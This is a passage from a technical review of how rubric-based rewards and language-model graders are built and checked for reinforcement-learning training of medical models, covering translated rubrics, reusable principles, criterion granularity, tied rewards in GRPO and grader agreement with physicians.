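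One of these conversations, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance. The translated rubric required a Brazilian emergency number and penalized the answer for leaving out self-administered aspirin. The answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. None of the 54 answers from 18 models earned the 9 points for the emergency call under the translated rubric, while 48 did under the adapted one.

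The problem would barely show on a leaderboard, because the models' average score rose by only 0.027 with the adapted version and their ranking stayed much the same. It could matter more in training, where the policy learns nothing from the emergency-call criterion unless at least one answer in a group names a Brazilian number. When one does, even by chance, GRPO will reinforce that answer.

### Turning judgments into reusable principles

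Physicians still have to spend time revising rubrics for every new question. To avoid this, Lyu and colleagues condensed their revised rubrics into 119 principles. They first sorted the rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Within each category, software grouped criteria with similar meanings, GPT-5.1 summarized each group in one sentence, and physicians edited the sentences until they agreed.

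For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the categories, looks up the matching principles (22.9 on average) and turns them into 7 to 20 specific criteria. It would presumably classify the message about the feverish six-week-old as an emergency, from a layperson, with uncertainty that only an examination can resolve. Under one principle for that kind of uncertainty, a response should state the limits of remote advice, avoid a definitive diagnosis and offer a concrete way to find out more. The resulting criterion might be "says that a clinician needs to examine the baby to rule out a serious infection".

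Training with principles worked at least as well as training with the physicians' own revisions on HealthBench, but worse on all three LLMEval-Med measures. One possible reason is that three of the four ways of sorting the rubrics (urgency, uncertainty and expertise) closely match HealthBench themes, which would favour the principles on that test.

The clearer advantage of principles is that developers can apply them to more questions without extra work from physicians. Adding 16,872 questions raised the HealthBench Hard score from 24.4 to 27.2. In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues kept computation fixed and varied the number of different questions from 1,000 to 20,000. The score rose throughout, although the gains became smaller. A larger model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the expanded set, reached 33.4.

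### Why 29 criteria worked where four failed

*Health-SCORE* applies the same idea more compactly, with 29 reusable criteria. Yang and colleagues grouped physicians' criteria from HealthBench's health-data conversations by similarity of meaning, then reviewed and cleaned up the groups by hand. Two domain experts checked 500 of the assignments and agreed on 95 per cent. The work took several weeks, far less than the 11 months HealthBench needed, but it relied on the criteria physicians had already written for HealthBench.

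Yang and colleagues describe the resulting reward as competitive with physicians' case-specific criteria. On health-data tasks, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.345 when trained with this reward and 0.321 when trained with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. That difference is small, and the training and test examples both came from a set of only 477 health-data conversations.

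This seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues, whose fixed rubric of four general criteria did worse than case-specific ones. The main difference is that Yang and colleagues select criteria for each prompt. Before a prompt is used for training, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 29 criteria from 1 to 5, and only those above a threshold count. On average 11.5 remain, close to the 10.5 that physicians wrote per conversation. For example, a criterion about the format of a clinical note applies when someone asks for a note, but not when a parent asks about a fever. When Yang and colleagues applied all 29 criteria to every prompt as a fixed rubric, the score fell from 0.345 to 0.051, well below the 0.278 achieved with a reward based only on whether the answer followed instructions.

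The reward may not be the only cause of that collapse. The policy also sees the criteria in its prompt, and the full list runs to more than 1,100 tokens, with many irrelevant criteria. Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-5 without training it, and its score dropped from 0.597 to 0.486 when it received the full list instead of a selection. The full list could easily confuse a small model more.

The criteria also differ in content. "Identifies contraindication risk and, if appropriate, recommends an alternative" gives a grader more to look for than "the answer is correct". Fewer answers will tie with eleven or twelve verdicts than with four. The studies also used different baselines for their reusable criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared theirs with case-specific criteria written using a reference answer, whereas *Health-SCORE* used criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone, which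 were easier to beat.

Reusable criteria rely on the grading model for some of the medical knowledge that physicians put into the original criteria, and selection can't remove this drawback. For example, one of the 29 is met if the answer "makes the correct diagnosis based on latest clinical guidelines and evidence". A physician writing for a single case would name the diagnosis, but here the grading model has to know it.

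### Models write and check each other

The last option is to have models write the criteria without physicians. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this, partly in response to what it describes as a "substantial" gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics in *RubricBench* (2026). *RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen so that superficial features such as length tend to favor the worse one. Experts wrote a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answers. However, *Rubricon* (2026) lists general-purpose collections such as HelpSteer3 and RewardBench2 as sources of the pairs. The gap is therefore a reason for caution about model-written rubrics in general, but it doesn't measure how much worse they are in medicine.

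Zhu and colleagues try to filter out any one model's mistakes by combining criteria from several models. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes criteria with medical or logical errors and groups those that make the same point. The procedure keeps only points that all three models proposed, up to ten per question, and adds two general criteria, on factual correctness and appropriateness. It produced rubrics for 5,166 prompts.

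Two medical experts compared these criteria with criteria from one of the three models alone. The comparison covered 17 questions, with 136 criteria from each method. The experts judged every criterion on four properties without knowing which method had produced which list.

| Share of criteria passing | One model (expert A / B) | Three-model consensus (expert A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medically valid | 98.5% / 98.5% | 100% / 100% |
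| Checks a single point | 88.2% / 89.0% | 83.1% / 86.0% |
| Clinically relevant | 86.8% / 86.0% | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| Not redundant | 97.8% / 93.4% | 95.6% / 90.4% |

Only the difference in relevance is larger than the statistical uncertainty. Consensus removed nearly all the criteria that wouldn't improve an answer. It could barely improve validity, which was already almost perfect.

The experts judged only the criteria on the list, so the study can't show what was missing from it. Requiring all three models to agree makes omissions more likely. If only one model includes a criterion that a six-week-old shouldn't have ibuprofen, that criterion is dropped. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that all three models may make the same error. The study also didn't include any physician-written lists for comparison.

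Zhu and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same prompts with each set of criteria. On HealthBench Hard, the version trained with consensus criteria scored 32.7, while those trained with a single model's criteria scored 23.6 to 26.0. Averaged over six medical tests, the consensus version led the best single-model version by only 0.3 points. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions about things like format, the consensus version scored 45.3, while every single-model version scored above 80. Each result comes from one training run, so it is hard to say how much of these differences is due to the criteria.

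Zhu and colleagues' 32.7 is higher than the 22.9 that Lyu and colleagues obtained with physician-revised criteria, but the comparison can't show that three models write better criteria than physicians do. Both studies started from a Qwen3 model of the same size and used Qwen3-32B as the grader in training. However, Lyu and colleagues typically stopped after about 20 updates, when performance levelled off, while Zhu and colleagues continued for 483. The prompts also differed.

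### Are physicians the right authority?

All these methods treat physicians' judgment as the standard to reach or approximate. Mutisya and colleagues (2025) question this in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, a critique of HealthBench, because individual physicians' opinions are, they argue, weaker evidence than clinical guidelines. Medicine conventionally ranks expert opinion below trials and systematic reviews, and guideline panels are supposed to weigh all of this evidence. *GAPS* similarly objects that HealthBench's criteria are not formally linked to this ranking of evidence.

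Some of the evidence above supports the objection. Hisada and colleagues found that some of HealthBench's criteria contain weakly supported medical claims. The physicians in *ClinAlign* split two to one on nearly half the pairs of answers, so a rubric written by one physician could easily reward an answer that another would reject.

One reply is that physicians mostly write what guidelines already say. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of real treatment outcomes, checked this for HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark built from clinicians' own chats with models. Passages in authoritative guidelines supported 881 of 985 clinical criteria, or about 89 per cent, which the paper lowers to 86 per cent to allow for some errors. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria, or just under 3 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did the matching, followed by manual checks, but a model searching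 for supporting passages may accept weak matches. The result also can't be assumed to hold for the original HealthBench, which has different conversations and criteria.

Guidelines also leave gaps that someone has to fill. The same analysis set aside another 150 criteria as non-clinical because they concerned matters such as formatting or asking for missing information. The guideline contained nothing relevant to 67 of the clinical criteria, and for 9 it stated that consensus or evidence was lacking. Guidelines differ between countries and go out of date. The Japanese version of HealthBench had to replace American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones, and Japan revised its hypertension guideline in 2025.

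A developer can use published evidence for the medical facts and physicians for the priorities. For example, GPT-5.5 had to consult Japanese government agencies, medical societies and package inserts for its drafts, and physicians then decided what to keep. None of the training experiments described here compares guideline-derived criteria with physician-written ones, so it is still unknown whether the source of the facts changes the trained model.

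## How many criteria, and how finely divided

The rubric's writer also has to decide how many criteria to include, how much to combine in each one, and how specific to make each one to the case. Case-specific criteria did better than four general ones in the runs described earlier, but a case-specific rubric can still consist of three broad criteria or thirty narrow ones.

### Dividing one clinical criterion

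Rubric writers usually aim for atomic criteria, which each test one thing. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a criterion as indivisible. But *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) argues that "applied literally, atomicity degrades the signal". It advises writers to stop at the smallest meaningful unit, because dividing criteria further can steer training towards confidently wrong answers.

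The feverish six-week-old can illustrate both positions. Suppose a physician writes one compound criterion: "Says that 38.4 °C at six weeks needs emergency assessment today because it can mean a serious infection." Taken apart completely, it becomes six criteria: the answer mentions the temperature, mentions the age, recommends an assessment, calls it an emergency, says "today" and mentions serious infection. A writer who stops at meaningful units gets only two:

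- Tells the parent to take the infant for emergency assessment today (8 points)
- Explains that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection (3 points)

One reply is the short one quoted earlier: "A fever of 38.4 °C at six weeks needs emergency assessment today. Please go now." Another reads: "At six weeks, 38.4 °C can mean a serious infection. Have your doctor assess her later this week."

| Version of the criterion | "Go now" | "Later this week" |
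|---|---|---|
| One compound criterion | 0 | 0 |
| Six fragments, equal points | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Two meaningful units | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A strict grader would give the replies the same score on the compound criterion, though some graders credit half-met criteria. The fragments distinguish the replies, but they give the dangerous one two thirds of the points for containing the right words. It could easily make up the difference elsewhere in the rubric with a paragraph about fluids. With the two meaningful units, the gap is almost three times as wide, because a reply earns points for the action only if it also conveys the urgency.

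Mehta and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with such criteria, and it met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on held-out prompts. The prompts covered tasks such as scheduling and business writing, not medicine. The gain also reflects everything else about the data, so it doesn't show how much the choice of unit contributed. The researchers all work at Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in carefully written expert data.

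*RuACT* (2026), a paper from Zhejiang University and Huawei, includes a rubric from a medical training set that is too finely divided. The question describes a man with seizures and an extremely high level of ammonia in his blood, and asks how his disease is inherited. He has ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, which is X-linked recessive. Five of the rubric's ten criteria depend on recognising this disease or its inheritance, and before training, all eight sampled answers failed all five, so a single mistake could make an answer fail half the criteria.

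Partial credit caused the opposite problem after ordinary GRPO training. One answer wrongly concluded that the inheritance was autosomal recessive but still met six of the ten criteria, for a weighted score of 0.53. The criteria about laboratory findings and brain swelling are reasonable, but someone who asked only about inheritance would have received the wrong answer.

### More criteria, more reward levels

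The main benefit of a finer rubric is that fewer answers tie. Giving criteria unequal points also reduces ties. The six positive criteria in the original fever rubric, worth 8, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 points, can produce 20 different totals, compared with seven if all six were worth the same.

A writer can also get more levels by grading each criterion on a scale. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this as a middle ground between yes-or-no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

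A larger rubric should also give a more stable ranking. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, randomly split each rubric in half and ranked the same answers with both halves. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged only 0.27 on medical prompts when answers were scored by the usual sum of points, so a short rubric's ranking must depend a good deal on which criteria its author happened to include.

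Adding criteria eventually stops helping, because later ones tend to repeat earlier ones. Mei and colleagues, who use web research to write criteria for open-ended questions, cap the number of criteria per rubric to limit redundancy and noise.

### When every answer gets the same verdict

A criterion affects a GRPO update only if the sampled answers differ on it. With $p_j$ for the points of criterion $j$, $z_{ij}$ for the verdict on answer $i$ and $Z$ for the sum of the positive points, an answer's distance from the group's average reward is

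$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j p_j\,(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)$$

If all the answers get the same verdict on a criterion, the bracket is zero and the criterion drops out. Its points remain in $Z$, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $Z$.

*RuACT* trained Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts and model-written rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with eight answers per prompt, and measured how often all eight got the same result on a criterion. In 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to one group of answers, every answer satisfied the criterion 35.69 per cent of the time, and none did 25.19 per cent of the time. (Satisfying a negative criterion means avoiding the fault.) The paper calls these criteria saturated and unreachable, respectively. Their combined share, 60.88 per cent, hardly changed during training. Yazdani and colleagues found similar shares, 53 to 61 per cent, on medical prompts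 with three other models.

Dividing criteria more finely can raise or lower this share. Suppose a compound criterion covers three points, and each answer makes each point half the time, independently of the others. An answer then meets the criterion one time in eight, and all eight answers fail it in 34 per cent of groups. If the criterion were split into three, each new criterion would get a unanimous verdict in less than 1 per cent of groups. But if answers make each point 95 per cent of the time, the compound criterion is unanimous in 29 per cent of groups and each separate one in 66 per cent. Splitting therefore helps most with points the policy often misses.

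A saturated criterion can still be useful. If every answer currently avoids recommending ibuprofen for the six-week-old, the criterion against it has no effect on the update, but it will affect the update once some answer in a group recommends the drug.

### Teaching what is missing, refining what is too easy

*RuACT* treats unreachable and saturated criteria differently. The unreachable ones lack an answer that meets them. Drawing 64 more answers from the untrained model produced a success for only 21 per cent of these criteria. The model could meet them but almost never did so without being told to: when the researchers added the criterion to the prompt, the share of answers meeting it rose from 1.13 to 91.25 per cent.

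Their first remedy uses this ability. The policy receives the question again with up to three unreachable criteria attached and writes one more answer. If this answer scores higher than all eight ordinary ones, training goes through the best ordinary answer token by token and moves the policy's probabilities towards those it has when the criteria are in its prompt. Only about 45 per cent of the prompted answers outscored all eight, which suggests that concentrating on the missing criteria often made answers worse on others.

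The second remedy divides a saturated criterion into narrower ones. If all eight replies explain how to measure the baby's temperature, for instance, a model might propose "says which kind of thermometer to use" and "says where to place it". The method keeps up to three of these child criteria, and only those on which the current answers differ. The parent criterion keeps half of the original points and its $m$ children split the other half equally, so that answer $i$ earns

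$$\frac{p_j}{Z}\left[\frac{1}{2}z_{ij}+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}c_{ik}\right]$$

where $c_{ik}$ is the verdict on child $k$. This way, extra detail about thermometers can't make temperature measurement more important than the physician intended.

The table shows the medical results for Qwen3-4B, as percentages. The HealthBench column is based on a sample of 500 conversations.

| Training | *Rubrics as Rewards* test prompts | HealthBench |
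|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 53.6 | 37.6 |
| Teaching only | 55.2 | 38.6 |
| Refining only | 55.5 | 38.8 |
| Both | 56.3 | 40.1 |
| GRPO that skips groups with tied total rewards | 56.3 | 39.3 |

Both remedies help, but the much simpler change in the last row achieves most of the same gain. The runs share a single random seed, so a difference of 0.8 points may not mean much. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the two remedies together gained 1.4 points over ordinary GRPO on HealthBench and only 0.1 on the other test. Language models did all the grading, although the combined method was still ahead when a second grader was used.

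A side experiment shows why more reward levels aren't always an improvement. The researchers asked an independent judge model which answer in each pair was better, and checked how often the reward favoured the same answer. The original criteria matched the judge 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and gave the two answers different rewards in 66 per cent of pairs. With child criteria, agreement rose to 60.8 per cent and the share of pairs with different rewards rose to 89 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the child criteria so that they no longer matched, that share rose to 90 per cent, but agreement fell to 53.6 per cent. The shuffled criteria broke ties almost at random, and GRPO would still have reinforced the answers that scored higher.

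Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to add detail where good answers tie. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward contains errors only in how it orders them. If training then balances reward against drift from the starting model, the average true quality of the trained model's answers is a weighted average:

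$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)\propto e^{u/\beta}$$

Here $u$ is the reward, $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer that gets this reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on drift. The weights $w(u)$ are scaled to integrate to 1. The exponential gives more weight to errors about high-scoring answers. With $\beta$ = 0.2, an error at the top of the reward scale counts about twelve times as much as one in the middle.

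In one experiment, GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers at a time and revised the rubric to capture the difference. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the initial health rubrics scored 0.300 on HealthBench. Training on rubrics revised after one comparison of very good answers raised the score to 0.316, and four comparisons raised it to 0.335. When those four comparisons drew on a more varied set of models, the score reached 0.351. One comparison of merely good answers lowered it to 0.291. Revising a rubric changes both its content and its length, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more criteria, but they do suggest that the distinctions the new criteria draw matter.

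### The cost of a verdict

Every extra criterion also adds work for the grader. The *RuACT* runs used 64 prompts per training step with eight answers each, or 512 answers, and the rubrics averaged about 9.6 criteria. Judging each criterion separately takes about 4,900 verdicts per step and nearly a million over the 200 steps. An exact-match reward would take 512 letter comparisons per step. With 19 criteria per prompt, the median in Mehta and colleagues' data, the grader would have to give about 9,700 verdicts per step.

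Implicit aggregation takes less computation but doesn't give a separate verdict on each criterion. Judging only the criteria likely to make a difference would also reduce computation, while keeping separate verdicts on those criteria. Three fifths of the criteria cancel out in each group, so this could avoid much of the judging if one can predict which ones will.

### Borrowing from exam theory

Yazdani and colleagues, in work done partly at Microsoft, address this with item response theory, which test designers use to work out how much each exam question reveals about a candidate. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats the criteria as exam questions and the answers as candidates. Each answer has an unknown quality $\theta_i$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which says how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The probability that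 answer $i$ satisfies criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the quality that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, with a term that holds extreme estimates back:

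$$r_i=\arg\max_\theta\left[\sum_j \log P(z_{ij}\mid\theta)-\frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

An unexpected verdict moves this estimate more than an expected one. For a criterion that an answer of a given quality would satisfy 10 per cent of the time, a pass pulls the estimate up nine times as hard as a failure pulls it down. At 90 per cent, the ratio reverses. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. On medical prompts, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8 to 3.6 per cent.

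The same model estimates how much a verdict would reveal before the grader gives it. This quantity, the Fisher information, is

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P(1-P)},\qquad u=a_j(\theta-b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $P$ is $\Phi(u)$. It is highest when a pass and a failure are equally likely. After each criterion, the method updates its estimates for the whole group and picks the unjudged criterion with the most information.

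Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, one of them medical, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. The table gives the percentage of available points that the trained policies earned. In these runs, the network that predicts difficulty and discrimination didn't change during training.

| Reward and criteria judged in training | Medical | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of points, all criteria | 66.8 | 73.8 |
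| Sum of points, random half | 64.0 | 71.4 |
| Response theory, all criteria | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Response theory, random half | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Response theory, most informative half | 68.2 | 73.9 |

The new reward did about as well with the most informative half of the criteria as the sum of points did with all of them. Using half the criteria cut grading time on the medical and science prompts by about half and the total time per step by 24 to 29 per cent. Letting the network keep learning raised the average when grading all the criteria to 75.5. Policies trained on the new reward also wrote shorter answers than those trained on points. But each result comes from one training run, and the advantage didn't hold for other models. Rubric Response Theory was 0.2 points behind ordinary GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 ahead with Llama-3.1-8B, measured by the share of criteria met.

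The method assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, so a better answer is more likely to satisfy each of them. The two original replies to the parent don't fit this assumption, because one is better on urgency and the other on completeness. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with such trade-offs may need more than one quality score. The model also treats verdicts as independent once quality is known, but their check found that similarly worded criteria, like those about OTC deficiency, still overlapped.

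The reward formula also omits the physician's points, so a criterion that requires a warning about a lethal drug interaction affects the reward only as evidence of the answer's general quality. Selecting criteria by how much information they provide adds to the risk. If 98 per cent of answers avoid a dangerous recommendation, checking for it provides less than a fifth as much information as checking an equally discriminating criterion that half the answers pass. The method would therefore tend to skip that check, and the occasional dangerous answer would go unpenalised. A developer could avoid this by always judging the safety criteria and applying the selection only to the rest.

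### Setting the points

Most point values come from someone's judgment, as in HealthBench and *Rubrics as Rewards*. Mei and colleagues instead give every criterion the same weight, so a requirement's influence depends on how many criteria the writer divides it into. Splitting "take the infant for emergency assessment today" into three criteria, for example, triples its influence.

Other methods adjust the points during training. One in the *RuACT* comparison multiplies them by

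$$1+2\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of the group's answers that satisfy the criterion. A criterion that half the answers satisfy gets 1.5 times its usual weight, and one with a unanimous verdict keeps its original weight, which still cancels. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the HealthBench score of Qwen3-4B from 37.6 to 38.5 but lowered that of Qwen3-1.7B from 26.5 to 25.6.

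The exact points seem to matter little on most prompts. Yazdani and colleagues compared advantages calculated from points with advantages calculated by counting the satisfied criteria. The two had a cosine similarity of 97.8 per cent on medical prompts, where 100 would mean that both push the policy in exactly the same direction. This fits the earlier result that removing the category labels did no harm. But even with an average that high, there can be exceptions like the original fever case, where raising emergency assessment from 8 points to 10 reverses which reply GRPO reinforces.

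## Choosing a grader and checking it against physicians

A criterion helps training only if the grader applies it roughly as a physician would. The training runs described so far used graders ranging from a four-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.5, and a developer needs a way to choose among them.

The usual way to check a grader comes from HealthBench, and later benchmarks such as *LiveMedBench* (2026) follow it. The developer collects real answers, preferably from the model that will be trained, and has at least two physicians independently judge every criterion. Each candidate grader then judges the same criteria on the same answers. Because physicians don't always agree, the developer compares the grader's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other. The developer also checks whether the grader's mistakes are mostly in one direction, since a grader that is usually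 too generous affects training differently from one that makes random mistakes.

### Why raw agreement flatters a lenient grader

The obvious measure of a grader is the share of verdicts on which it agrees with a physician. In a made-up example, a physician judges 100 criteria and finds 80 met and 20 not met. Two graders then judge the same criteria.

| | Lenient grader | Balanced grader |
|---|---|---|
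| Physician "met", grader "met" | 80 | 72 |
| Physician "met", grader "not met" | 0 | 8 |
| Physician "not met", grader "met" | 16 | 8 |
| Physician "not met", grader "not met" | 4 | 12 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Both graders agree with the physician 84 times, but the lenient one catches only 4 of the 20 failures. The F1 score shows the difference. For a verdict $v$, it is

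$$F1_v=\frac{2\,n_v^{\text{both}}}{n_v^{\text{physician}}+n_v^{\text{grader}}}$$

where the numerator counts the times both gave that verdict, and the denominator adds up how often each of them gave it. For "not met", the lenient grader gets 2 × 4/(20 + 4) = 0.33. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so the 20 failures count as much as the 80 successes. A grader that always answered "met" would have 80 per cent raw agreement but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

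Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and the physician each gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. The lenient grader marks "met" 96 times, so it would agree with the physician 77.6 per cent of the time by chance. Its observed agreement of 84 per cent is only 6.4 percentage points higher.

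Raw agreement can also make a grader look better than it is. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged most of the answers from two small models incorrect. The physicians' raw agreement on these answers was high, but their agreement beyond chance was lower. A grader that rejected nearly every answer would also have had high raw agreement with the physicians.

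### What the HealthBench verdicts show

OpenAI released 60,896 physician verdicts for checking HealthBench's grader. They come from 186 physicians and cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Nearly all the cases have exactly two verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the verdicts and found that physicians judged the criterion met 77.0 per cent of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5 per cent of cases.

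GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these physicians. Physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme, so the grader agreed with them about as well as another physician would. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that 0.709 probably reflects the physicians' disagreement more than a weakness of the model, because no grader can agree with two physicians who contradict each other.

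Disagreement among physicians limits how high a grader can score, but the limit is above GPT-4.1's 0.709. If every case has two verdicts and all the verdicts are pooled, an ideal grader would match the physicians wherever they agree and answer "not met" wherever they split. With the rates above, its macro F1 would be about 0.86. GPT-4.1 may therefore be as reliable as another physician and still make many avoidable mistakes.

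Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the variation. They coded each verdict as 1 or 0 and divided the variance into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything specific to the case, plus chance |

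The remaining 81.8 per cent includes more than disagreement between physicians, although the paper tends to treat it all as disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder also contains differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognised. We can roughly separate the two using the disagreement rate. If two verdicts on the same case differ 22 per cent of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60 per cent of it. A little over 20 per cent comes from differences between answers on which physicians agree.

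The small physician share still means that a few unusually strict or lenient doctors can't be causing most of the disagreement. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criteria also account for only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Disagreement seems to depend instead on how a particular answer fits a particular criterion. Some of it may also come from individual physicians being inconsistent, which the data can't show because no physician judged the same case twice.

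### Missing context and medical ambiguity

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing stood out as a cause of disagreement. For part of the data, physicians had separately decided as a group what type of uncertainty, if any, each conversation contained. Physicians disagreed on 13.2 per cent of cases from conversations with no uncertainty and 13.4 per cent when medicine itself has no clear answer. The rate rose to 28.0 per cent when the uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which more than doubled the odds of disagreement.

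The fever case suggests how this could happen. Suppose the parent doesn't give the baby's age, and the model replies that babies under three months need emergency assessment today while older ones can often stay at home. One physician might decide that this meets the criterion "says the infant needs emergency assessment today", and another might reject it because the advice is conditional. If the parent had written "six weeks", they would have no reason to disagree. Medical ambiguity causes less disagreement, perhaps because physicians who are unsure of the right treatment can still agree on whether an answer expresses the uncertainty.

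A developer could therefore make verdicts more consistent by adding missing facts to prompts, or by stating in the criterion whether conditional advice counts. Some prompts should still omit facts, since a medical model should learn to ask for missing details. The benefit would also be limited, because the uncertainty labels explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

Physicians also agreed more on clearly good or clearly bad answers than on borderline ones. This is partly automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality with the same verdicts that define disagreement. It still matters when choosing answers for a grader test, because the answers in a GRPO group are often similar. A grader tested on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers may look more reliable than it will be in training.

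### Case-specific criteria

All the HealthBench verdicts discussed above concern the 34 consensus criteria. Most training uses case-specific criteria, so GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is weak evidence of how well it would judge whether an answer gives the right dose of clotting factor. Such a criterion might be easier to judge because it names the dose, or harder because it requires more medical knowledge.

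In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians per case judged whether an existing model's answer met the case-specific criteria while they reviewed those criteria. On 911 criteria that both physicians judged with the same wording, Hisada and colleagues found 75.6 per cent raw agreement, a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756.

That macro F1 is higher than the HealthBench figures, but this doesn't mean that case-specific criteria are easier, because raw agreement was slightly lower than the 77.5 per cent in the HealthBench data. The final Japanese verdicts were 48 per cent "met", and with a split this even, macro F1 comes out close to raw agreement. The HealthBench verdicts are 77 per cent "met", and that imbalance pulls macro F1 down.

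The physicians' disagreements also added up to large differences in score. Hisada and colleagues scored each answer separately from each physician's verdicts, and the two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average. By comparison, the GRPO update depended on a gap of 0.04 between the two fever replies.

### Nine graders on the same answers

Hisada and colleagues then tested nine grader configurations, using five models with different amounts of reasoning, against a gold set of 997 verdicts on 77 answers. A group that included physicians had settled the disagreements to produce the gold set. The table shows six of the nine configurations. The last row compares one physician with another instead of with the gold set. A negative average error means the grader scored answers too low.

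| Grader | Macro F1 | Kappa | Mean score gap | Average error | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 0.70 | 0.144 | −0.05 | own hardware |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.70 | 0.187 | −0.09 | $5.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | 0.69 | 0.184 | −0.14 | $0.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | 0.65 | 0.180 | −0.08 | own hardware |
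| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 0.65 | 0.226 | −0.19 | $2.26 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.59 | 0.261 | −0.22 | $1.11 |
| Second physician | 0.756 | 0.51 | 0.235 | – | – |

The researchers fixed the selection rule before comparing the graders, so that they could not later pick whichever one gave the most attractive results. A grader qualified if its macro F1 was reliably less than 0.03 below the best grader's. Among those that qualified, they preferred a model they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one. They would have excluded any grader that often produced unreadable output or that repeated its verdict less than 90 per cent of the time when regrading an answer. They chose Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning as the main grader and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second.

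The 200-step *RuACT* run needed about a million verdicts. At the listed prices, that many would cost $840 with Gemini and $5,860 with Opus, although the two graders had nearly the same macro F1. Qwen has no fee per verdict, but at the measured speed of about 6,550 verdicts an hour on one GPU, a million would take more than six days. Letting Qwen reason before answering made it slower and less accurate.

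All nine graders were too strict on average, but by very different amounts. Qwen and Opus had almost identical macro F1 scores, yet Opus's answer scores were further from the physicians'. Macro F1 weights every criterion equally, so it doesn't show whether mistakes fall on criteria worth 2 points or 10, or whether several mistakes on one answer push its score in the same direction. A developer who plans to use the answer score as a reward should also compare the graders' answer scores with the physicians'.

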